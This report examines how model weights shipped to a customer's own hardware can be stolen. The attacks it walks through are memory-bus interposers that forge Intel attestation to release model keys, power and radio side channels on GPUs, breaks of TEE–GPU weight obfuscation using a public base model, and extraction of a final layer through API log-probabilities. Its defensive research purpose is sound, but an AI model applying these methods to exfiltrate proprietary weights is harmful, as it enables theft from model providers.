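TEE.fail targeted a small Intel program that certifies the machine's attestation. Intel's SGX, which protects part of an application, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, both depend on this program. To sign something, it multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number k that it uses only once. To save time, it prepares a table of multiples of the point and works through k a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry that those bits select. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 fetches. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched each fetched entry against it to recover k.

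Knowing k for one signature is enough to calculate the permanent signing key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme Intel uses here, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + rd) / k  (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private signing key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can solve for d:

d = (sk − h) / r  (mod n)

Chuang and colleagues obtained the key from a single signing operation on a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". They could then sign attestation reports for any software on any computer.

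On AMD servers, TEE.fail recovered a signing key that OpenSSL, a common encryption library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. AMD added it because earlier attackers had used software to look for repeated ciphertexts, but it doesn't stop an interposer. The recovered key belonged to software in the virtual machine and was not the key that AMD's chips use for attestation. The experiment therefore shows that protected secrets can leak on AMD servers, but not that an attacker could forge AMD's attestation reports.

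### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail grew out of WireTap, which a team from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, disclosed a month earlier. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM at about the same time as WireTap. Keysight (2025), which sells test equipment, puts the cost of the devices used in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

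| Attack | Memory type | What the device does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | An Intel SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Records encrypted traffic | An Intel signing key for both SGX and TDX |

Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same physical location in memory. The attacker can then use one address to read what a protected program has stored at the other, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only allow an attacker to recognise values.

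WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. Those times presumably exclude building the device and preparing the software, which an attacker has to do only once.

### How a forged report releases the weights

Normally, the key broker sends a nonce, receives a signed report and releases the model key if the measurements match. A recipient with Intel's signing key can write a report for an unprotected machine. The recipient fills in the approved measurements, which it can copy from a legitimate startup, the nonce it has just received and a public key of its own. The report passes every check, so the broker encrypts the model key with that public key and releases it. The recipient decrypts the model key and then the weights.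 Later safeguards, such as permissions that expire, have no effect on this readable copy.

NVIDIA's design also requires a report from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from a GPU. This let them run GPU workloads that passed NVIDIA's attestation but had no TEE protection. They attacked two applications this way, one of which was a chat interface for a language model. Both used dstack, software from the company Phala for running containers in TDX.

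The combined certificate that Fortanix describes is meant to detect when a processor report and a GPU report come from different machines. It may not detect this attack, because if the processor's report records the link between the two, the attacker can forge that link too.

WireTap shows that a forged report can make a remote system hand over a secret. The researchers used one to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data encrypted, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. A model's key broker relies on similar evidence when it decides whether to release the model's key.

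An attacker can also get a secret without forging anything. In another experiment on Secret's software, Chuang and colleagues read a node's private key out of protected memory and used it to obtain the master key that all nodes share. The release of a model key similarly depends on a temporary private key. An attacker who read that key while the genuine virtual machine was using it could decrypt the broker's message. The attacker would have few chances to observe a temporary key, but extracting Intel's key took only one observation. This method might also work on AMD servers, including those in NVIDIA's reference implementation, because it doesn't need AMD's attestation key.

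### "Out of scope" in the customer's own building

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing out that it had excluded such attacks in 2021. Its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data, so Intel declined to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the same answer for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

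Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its newer processors that makes it harder to exploit redirected memory accesses, as Battering RAM does. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors through an update.

The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre. An intruder there would have to get past guards and biometric locks, fit the interposer to a working server and come back for the data, and several people would probably notice. Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to consider how well the machine's owner protects it.

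That advice doesn't protect the provider from a recipient who wants the weights, because the guards work for the recipient. The recipient's staff can shut the server down for a weekend, fit the device and remove it before the provider's next visit, and to the provider this would look like maintenance. The recipient's security still helps against a single dishonest employee, who would have to do all this without being caught on the employer's cameras. A bank or hospital also has a reputation and a supply contract to lose. These are good reasons to expect that most customers won't try, but they depend on the customer rather than the chip.

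The Gemini server that Google sells for customers' own sites runs its confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. The Ritual engineer writes that TEE.fail covers every TDX-capable Intel processor since the fourth Xeon generation. Before installation, the customer sends Google the server's identification numbers, so Google could refuse reports from any other machine. This would stop someone from using a key taken from a different server, but not stop the customer from taking the key from the approved one.

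Amazon's AI Factories depend on Nitro. The engineer says Nitro relies on a hypervisor for isolation and doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an insider with physical access. He is writing about Amazon's cloud, and AWS may have added protection for machines in customers' buildings. If it hasn't, someone with an interposer could read the data in main memory directly, without having to recognise ciphertexts.

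### Fixes and new attacks in 2026

Encryption that changes with every write would defeat the dictionary. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers used it, but they could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel moved to the simpler method so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

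Most of the proposed workarounds are meant to establish who has the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), sets out a format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A provider could then accept only machines that, say, a trusted cloud company has endorsed. Proof of Cloud, a project by several companies that use TEEs, instead sends people to confirm where a machine is.

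These methods suit a provider that rents protected servers from a company it trusts. In black-box distribution, the problem is that the recipient owns the machine, and an endorsement would only confirm that. Even if AWS owned an AI Factory in a customer's data centre and truthfully endorsed it, the customer's staff could still reach the machine. An endorsement would be more useful for an appliance in a third party's data centre, such as the one Cirrascale offers for Gemini, where the customer can't touch the hardware.

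AMD's attestation has also failed without any probe, on one older generation of processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server chips. The attackers first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on its built-in security processor. They then used a second flaw to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because those keys depend on the seed and the firmware version, someone with the seed could forge a signed report that the firmware is fully up to date. A provider can respond by refusing Milan processors, but avoiding TEE.fail the same way would mean giving up Intel's current servers.

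### Inferring weights from power use

A chip must work with readable weights, and the power it draws depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Part of that power goes into changing the bits in registers, the small stores that hold intermediate results. An attacker who knows the input can guess a weight, predict how many bits will change, and compare the prediction with a measurement. Suppose a register starts at zero and then receives the product of the input and a weight that is either 2 or 3:

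| Input | If the weight is 2 | If the weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 = 0110, two bits change | 9 = 1001, two bits change |
| 5 | 10 = 1010, two bits change | 15 = 1111, four bits change |

The attacker can tell the two guesses apart with an input of 5 but not with an input of 3. Real measurements are very noisy, so the attacker records many runs and chooses the weight whose predictions correlate best with the recordings, which are called traces. This is correlation power analysis, which cryptographers developed to extract keys from smart cards. It also works with the radio waves that changing currents give off.

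Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used it to recover weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern models. They held a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, while it ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, each an 8-bit integer.

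GPUs are hard to measure because they do so many calculations at once. They run threads (separate streams of work) in groups of 32. An earlier attack, BarraCUDA, modelled one thread and treated the others as noise. Horvath and colleagues instead added up the predicted changes in the 16 registers that a group fills using the same weight:

P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

Each Hamming distance (HD) is the number of bits that change in one register. The new method also combined measurements from different moments, since an image network applies the same weight to many parts of a picture. It needed a few hundred thousand traces at most on average, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. With three moments combined, it found one weight after about 10,000 traces.

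The researchers made the task easier by setting three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single unknown weight. Nobody can do this with a language model, because the user chooses words but not the numbers that the model's first table assigns to them. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to measure the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores instead.

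### Measuring an RTX 4090 from a metre away

In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights stored at 16 bits each. They could tell from the antenna's signal how many tokens the model had generated, and the signal also contained traces of the weights.

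The team tested how much an attacker could recover if they already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to find the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. In tests on three of the model's tables, using 2 million traces, the correct weight ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The team describes the result as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical, and notes that metal shielding would block the signal at this distance.

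Shielding helps less against an owner who can put a probe inside the case. But the owner would have to remove a powerful GPU's heatsink to get close to the chip, and without other cooling the chip could overheat and shut down.

A thief may not need to recover every weight. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a much smaller set. A thief who can download the public model has to recover only the added weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million in total, a typical LoRA addition might be two thin tables with 65,536 weights between them. That is still more than 200 times as many weights as Horvath and colleagues recovered, and a large model has hundreds of such tables.

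### Why complete models are harder

Three of the Kraken researchers also co-wrote a more sceptical study. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) argues that recovering a few early weights is little evidence that a whole network can be recovered. The study simulated an attacker who could measure the bit changes without noise. Such an attacker can extract a complete AES key with fewer than ten traces, but even 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of a small image network exactly.

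Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. The networks stored numbers in a 16-bit floating-point format, which can represent only certain values. Between 8 and 16, these values are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8 and the next product is either 0.010 or 0.011, the total becomes 8.0078 in both cases. The two candidate weights leave identical bits in the register, so no measurement of the register can distinguish them for that input. Totals tend to grow as a layer adds up more products, so later weights are harder to identify.

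Deeper layers are also harder to attack. The attacker must work through the layers in order, because the inputs to each layer depend on the weights before it. A trained network also discards detail along the way, so many different pictures produce similar numbers in the later layers, and the attack needs varied numbers to tell candidate weights apart. On VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers, Qaiss and colleagues needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

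Rounding also helps the thief, because it removes many small errors before they spread. A copy with slightly wrong weights can classify pictures as well as the original. Making such a copy took 5,000 noise-free traces for the small network and 20,000 for VGG-11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost over $5,000. A thief who gets only the early layers can keep them and train the rest, which takes fewer labelled pictures than starting from nothing.

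Realistic noise made the attack much less accurate. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's physical measurements and applied it to EfficientNet-B0, a trained image network. With 12.24 million traces, they correctly recovered about a third of the first layer's 864 weights and under 2% of the second layer's.

| Target | Precision | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer image network (Horvath and colleagues) | 8-bit integer | Probe on the chip, chosen inputs | All 288 first-layer weights |
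| Llama 3.2 1B, about 1 billion weights (Horvath and colleagues) | 16-bit | Antenna at 100 cm, neighbouring weights known | One of three target weights ranked first |
| Small image network, 550,000 weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | 16-bit | Simulation without noise | Working copy |
| VGG-11, 9.7 million weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | 16-bit | Simulation without noise | Working copy |
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | 16-bit | Simulation without noise | Early layers only |
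| EfficientNet-B0 (Qaiss and colleagues) | 16-bit | Simulation with realistic noise | 33.9% of first-layer weights |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 layers. That is about 16,000 times as many weights as ResNet-18, which Qaiss and colleagues couldn't fully copy even with perfect measurements, and about 600 million times as many as the Kraken team recovered from real hardware. Better probes alone won't make it possible to copy a model this large, and Qaiss and colleagues think a practical attack will need new techniques.

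The researchers did not simulate models with integer weights, which avoid the floating-point rounding problem and which they suspect may be easier to attack. The layer that Kraken recovered completely had integer weights. Integer weights are common on small devices, so this untested case matters more for a camera or a robot than for data-centre GPUs.

### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

An owner with probes might also try to read the weights directly from the GPU's memory, where they stay readable even in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Jain and colleagues warn that someone could bypass the access controls by probing the hardware or tampering with its firmware. In June 2026 they presented CloakLM, a scrambling tool, to address this risk.

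CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the weights across non-adjacent two-megabyte memory pages. The GPU maps the addresses the model uses to the physical pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can repeat the shuffle while the service runs. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data across it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Adjacent pages backed over 90% of the address ranges they examined without CloakLM, and under 3% with it. They then copied the GPU's memory and tried to find an order for the pieces that made the model give a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes of one protected by CloakLM. Those 64 megabytes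 fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

The tool adds little delay to normal use. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 9 seconds for the smallest model and 36 for the largest. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Answers were no slower as long as the tool reshuffled only once every 1,000 or more passes through the model. The time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the connection rose from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which could hinder a thief in a hurry but hardly matters to an owner who has days to make the copy.

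A cleverer thief might not have to try every arrangement, because each page still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights. If the model is adapted from a public one, the thief could probably tell at once where each page belongs by comparing it with the public weights. The experiment didn't test this.

On a recipient's own server, the map would have to be inside a confidential virtual machine to keep it from the administrators. Even then, CloakLM would not protect against a forged attestation report, because a recipient who used one to get the model key could decrypt the original file without reading anything from the GPU.

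## Splitting a model between a phone's protected processor and its GPU

NVIDIA's newest server GPUs can shield weights from an administrator, but the GPU in a phone or laptop can't. The TEE beside it is usually too small and slow to run a model alone. Many phones have a TEE called TrustZone, which was built for small jobs such as guarding keys. On the test board in *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), TrustZone left 14 megabytes for protected programs, while AlexNet, an old image model, needs 242. A TEE with enough memory can still be too slow. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX. Each input took 23 seconds inside the TEE, and 4.3 seconds when the GPU did the heavy multiplication with readable weights.

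Researchers have therefore tried to split the work between the TEE and the GPU. The TEE disguises the weights and sends them to the GPU, the GPU multiplies the inputs by the disguised weights, and the TEE recovers the correct result from the output. Whoever controls the device can read everything the GPU holds, so the safety of the weights depends on how hard the disguise is to undo.

### The arithmetic of a disguise

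For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have four weights, arranged in a table W with the columns (3, 4) and (2, −1). To compute each output, the layer multiplies each input by the matching entry in one column and adds the results. For the input (2, 1), the outputs are 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3.

To disguise W, the TEE multiplies the columns by secret numbers, here 7 and 5, and swaps them:

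| Step | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original columns | TEE | (3, 4) and (2, −1) |
| Multiply by 7 and 5, then swap | TEE | (10, −5) and (21, 28) |
| Multiply the input (2, 1) by the disguised columns | GPU | (15, 70) |
| Swap back | TEE | (70, 15) |
| Divide by 7 and 5 | TEE | (10, 3) |

The saving grows with the size of the table. In BERT-Base, a small language model, a typical table has 768 rows and 768 columns, so the GPU does 768 multiplications for every division in the TEE.

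The TEE also has to mask the inputs it sends out and keep the restored outputs secret. Otherwise the device's owner could collect two inputs with their true outputs and solve for all four weights.

Adding a random number to every weight would be a much stronger disguise, but the TEE would then have to multiply the input by the whole table of random numbers to subtract their effect. That is as much work as the original multiplication. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-defeating. Designers who want speed have to use disguises with some structure, and attackers look for that structure.

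ShadowNet, presented at a security conference in 2023, was an early design of this kind for phones. It scaled each filter of an image model (the equivalent of a column) and added a random mask filter to it. To reduce the TEE's work, the unprotected side also computed the masks' contribution, so in the paper's example a layer with 64 filters leaves the TEE as 76. Sun and colleagues found that four image models took 61% to 221% longer to run with this protection.

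### Matching columns with a public model

Multiplying the column (3, 4) by 7 gives (21, 28), which is seven times as long but points in the same direction. Swapping columns doesn't change their directions either. This matters mainly because a thief can often compare the directions with those in a public model. Many companies start from such a model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own data.

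Suppose the public model's first column is (3.1, 3.9), which fine-tuning changed to (3, 4). A thief can compare the directions of two columns using their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine of (3.1, 3.9) with (21, 28) is 0.9996, and with (10, −5) it is 0.21, so (21, 28) belongs in the first position. Its length is 35 and the public column's is about 4.98, so the thief estimates the secret multiplier as 7.03. Dividing (21, 28) by that gives roughly (2.99, 3.99). The thief used the public column only to find the position and the multiplier, so the recovered column includes nearly all of what fine-tuning changed.

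Real models are easier to match than this example suggests, because columns with hundreds of entries rarely point the same way by chance. Wang and colleagues measured distance as one minus the cosine, so two columns that point the same way are 0 apart. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its public original and 0.80 away from the next closest public column.

Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches the columns and estimates the multipliers. It then briefly trains the copy on the protected model's answers, using less than 1% as much data as the original training. They tested it on BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 and the image model ViT-Base, with seven datasets and five published disguises, including ShadowNet. On the three smaller models, it put 99.98% to 100% of the columns back in order and recovered their lengths with over 98% accuracy.

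The copies were almost as good as the originals. When ShadowNet disguised a ViT-Base model that sorted pictures into 100 categories, the copy was right 89.5% of the time. A thief with the unprotected weights would have reached 92.8%, and a thief with only the public model and the same few answers would have reached 44.1%. Earlier designers had often tested their disguises by training a copy directly from the disguised weights, which in this case gives an accuracy of 1.2%. Those tests only ruled out a thief who didn't try to undo the disguise.

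### ArrowCloak and the attacks that broke it

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns the columns. The TEE picks a secret column v and adds a different multiple of it to each scaled column:

w̃ = pw + qv

With w = (3, 4), p = 7, q = 4 and v = (5, −8), the result is (41, −4), which points almost 60 degrees away from (3, 4). For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 78. The TEE computes 2×5 + 1×(−8) = 2, subtracts 4×2 from 78 to get 70, and divides by 7 to get the correct 10. This correction takes little computation because v is a single column.

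Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch produced copies only 1.10 times as accurate as those made by a thief without the weights. Against the older disguises, its copies were at least 1.64 times as accurate. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak. Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing the disguise amounts to solving the learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.

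The repair held for about a year. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that the hardness argument goes in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like learning with errors, but they hadn't shown, as they needed to, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem.

The disguise is weak in practice because every column gets a multiple of the same v. In a large table, this shared direction stands out enough for a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) to find it to within 0.032 degrees. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns and can then match them again. Liu and colleagues' attack needs only the disguised weights and the public base, and it works without querying the protected model. It matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns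 in six tests, and the three text and image classifiers it rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals 94.4% to 99.5% of the time. On BERT-Base it took 11.5 seconds.

ArrowCloak could use more secret columns. With 512 of them in BERT-Base, the copy agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But correcting for 512 columns takes the TEE about as much arithmetic as running those layers itself, so there is no longer a reason to use the GPU.

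A month later, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, are all cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds masks that lie in a few shared directions, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. None of these mixes one original column with another, apart from what the shared masks add. The Collapse attack undoes the full formula by comparing several disguised versions of the same table. These versions exist because the schemes change their secrets regularly to stop attackers from studying one version for too long.

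Copies made from ArrowCloak's disguised weights were 90.3% accurate on average across ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Copies made from unprotected weights were 91.1% accurate, and those made from the public base with the same small set of training data were 62.5% accurate. Collapse did equally well against *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025), though in LoRO's own tests a thief had done slightly worse than one without the weights. LoRO was appealing because it made a model only 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

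### Amulet's threat model and two-sided disguise

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) avoids the column-by-column disguises that take little computation. Its adversary is the device's owner, who controls the operating system, the GPU and all memory outside the TEE, and can run the model on any inputs, any number of times. The user's own data needs no protection, since it never leaves the device. Mao and colleagues leave side channels to other defences and don't try to stop anyone from copying the model by training on its answers.

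After attestation, the TEE receives the key, decrypts the model, disguises every layer and puts the disguised model in ordinary memory. Most earlier designs return to the TEE after every layer. Amulet uses it only twice per input, once to disguise the input and once to restore the final result. The GPU does all the computation in between on disguised numbers.

This works because each layer's disguise cancels the previous one. The TEE blends the weights on both sides with secret random tables:

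W̃ = Q₀⁻¹WQ₁

Q₀⁻¹, the inverse of Q₀, is the table that undoes it. If the input arrives as xQ₀, the GPU computes xQ₀ × Q₀⁻¹WQ₁ = xWQ₁. This is the correct output, xW, blended by Q₁. The next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁.

For the same W as before, let Q₀ have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and Q₁ the rows (1, 1) and (2, 3). The disguised columns are then (5, 2) and (8, 1), and neither is a multiple of an original column. The input (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), the GPU returns (16, 19), and undoing Q₁ gives (10, 3) again.

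An owner might try to learn the secret tables by choosing convenient inputs, such as all zeros. Amulet therefore subtracts a fresh random table T from each input X and blends what remains:

X̃ = P(X − T)Q₀

P is another fresh random table, which mixes the input's rows when there are several. The TEE computes T's effect on the first layer in advance, and the GPU adds it back in disguised form.

The nonlinear steps are harder. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the wrong result if the numbers are blended. Amulet temporarily swaps the blend for a shuffle and replaces each number with many positive multiples of itself. These multiples have the same sign as the original number, so ReLU keeps them all or zeroes them all. The GPU can therefore apply ReLU and then reverse the swap.

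### What Amulet costs

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on seven image models, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. The predicted labels never changed. For GPT-2, the slowdown was about 2.9 times at all four sizes.

Disguising a model also makes it bigger. ResNet-50, an image model, grew from 90 megabytes to 266. The slowdown figure excludes preparation time, because the TEE needs new random tables for every input. Preparing them takes 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, and Mao and colleagues expect the device to do this while idle. Their language tests classified sentences, which takes one pass through the model. A chatbot needs a pass for every token, so a 100-token answer could need more than a minute of preparation.

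The researchers ran all their experiments on a laptop with Intel's SGX and a separate NVIDIA graphics card. They expect the method to work on other TEEs, but a phone has less memory and a weaker GPU, so the laptop's figures are not a reliable guide to results on a phone.

Amulet returns only the final label. If an image model is 83% sure that a picture shows a cat, the TEE returns "cat" and withholds the 83%, because a thief can learn more about the model from confidence scores than from labels. Withholding the score also means that a doctor can't see whether the model was nearly certain or close to undecided, and an app can't identify doubtful cases to send to a person.

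### How far Amulet answers the attack

ArrowMatch as published shouldn't work against Amulet, because the disguised columns no longer point in the original directions. Mao and colleagues didn't run the attack, relying instead on a proof that each layer's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, and on charts in which the two look unrelated. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect support. Against their lighter disguise, which also mixes both rows and columns, Collapse's copies fell to 62.2% accuracy on average, about what a thief could achieve without the weights. But they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they didn't test Amulet.

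The proof is weaker than it sounds because it treats layers one at a time and assumes that they run strictly in sequence. The attention blocks of a language model, which relate tokens to one another, use several tables side by side with shared secrets. The disguise turns two of these tables, V and O, into N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON. Anyone can multiply the disguised tables, which cancels S and leaves N⁻¹(VO)N. The numbers on the diagonal of this product always have the same sum as those on the diagonal of VO. The owner can therefore learn some exact facts about the private weights and compare them with the public base.

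Multiplying the input to GELU, the nonlinear step in GPT-2, doesn't multiply the output by the same factor, so Amulet has to include each number unchanged among its multiples. The GPU then holds the layer's true values in shuffled order, although the paper presents a theorem that an observer learns nothing about them.

Neither leak amounts to theft of the model, and no published attack seems to have recovered a model from Amulet. But ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument, and people broke it by examining how the disguised columns were related to one another. Amulet addresses ArrowMatch, but its claim to reveal no more than the model's labels shouldn't be relied on until someone has attacked the attention blocks using a public base model. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes another scheme, describes the existing ones as either secure and slow or fast and insecure.

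### What a public base gives away

The successful attacks on full models all used the public base model to undo the disguise, and existing fingerprinting methods can usually identify which base a company used. TSQP, one of the five older schemes, trains the private model to differ from its base, but this helped only a little because a model pushed too far from its base loses accuracy. Fine-tuning with LoRA offered no protection, since ArrowMatch worked about as well on those models as on fully fine-tuned ones.

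Even if the private weights were perfectly disguised, a thief would still have a head start. The 62.5% in Zhou and colleagues' tests came from the public base model and a little training data, without the private weights. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this approach scored 72% for the largest model, compared with 91% with the private weights, so the provider could protect only the 19-point difference.

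Column matching requires a public model closely related to the protected one. When a model is trained from scratch and has no such public relative, Wang and colleagues accept that even the simpler disguises may be good enough. If an earlier version leaks, however, an attacker could use it as the base for an attack on the next one.

The provider of a fine-tuned model can also leave the public weights on the GPU and keep only the private additions in the TEE, as an earlier design called TEESlice does. The provider still has to mask the numbers passing between the two, or the phone's owner could work out the additions from them. TEESlice needs extra training to separate the private part from the public one, so a provider can't simply apply it to a finished model.

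## Copying a model through its answers

Even if hardware and obfuscation kept everyone from reading the model's weights, the recipient would still receive the answers it pays for, and could use them to work out parts of the model or to train another one.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a thief's two possible aims, fidelity and accuracy. A faithful copy gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, which in practice means recovering the weights or something equivalent to them. An accurate copy only has to do as well as the original on some kind of task. A company that wants a cheaper coding assistant needs accuracy, and its copy can have entirely different weights. Exact recovery has reached only one layer of a commercial language model, while copying behaviour has become common.

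### Why a model's scores reveal its width

A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Just before that, it holds a much shorter list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer W turns this list, g, into the scores z:

z = Wg

W has one row for each token and h columns, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, with 65 billion weights, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 scores are therefore computed from only 8,192 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

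Take a model that knows three words, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and has a hidden dimension of 2. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| C | (4, −3) | (4, −3, 1) |

The score for "maybe" is always the sum of the other two, so every set of scores lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who sees only the last column can discover this. C's scores are three times A's minus twice B's, and the scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of A's and B's. Only two of the sets of scores are independent, so the hidden dimension is 2.

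With a real model, the attacker collects the scores for more than h prompts and uses singular value decomposition to count how many sets of scores are independent. Because of rounding, no set is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, and their estimate of the hidden dimension was within one of the true value for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2 they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

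The same scores also reveal most of what there is to know about the final layer. Writing A's and B's scores side by side gives a table with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). This is

W̃ = WG

where the columns of G are the two secret hidden states. The attacker has W̃ but can't separate it into W and G. A model with W̃ as its final layer and G⁻¹g as its hidden state would give exactly the same scores, so the attacker knows the layer only "up to a linear transformation".

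*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how to narrow this down. Modern models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the scores lie on a curved surface, an ellipsoid. Fitting that surface leaves only a rotation unknown. An attacker can't learn the rotation from the model's answers, because the opposite rotation of the hidden state would cancel it.

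### What the attack cost and what changed afterwards

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that gave out all the scores. But OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. The researchers added the same large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, R. They could then calculate the score of each token i relative to R:

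zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The y values are the log-probabilities the service returned. Turning scores into log-probabilities shifts every score by the same amount, which the subtraction removes. The researchers could rebuild the full list of scores by repeating this with other tokens.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the final layer |
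|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 dimensions, and they deleted the data from the attack.

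The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer. Their attack mattered because nobody had previously taken exact weights from a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

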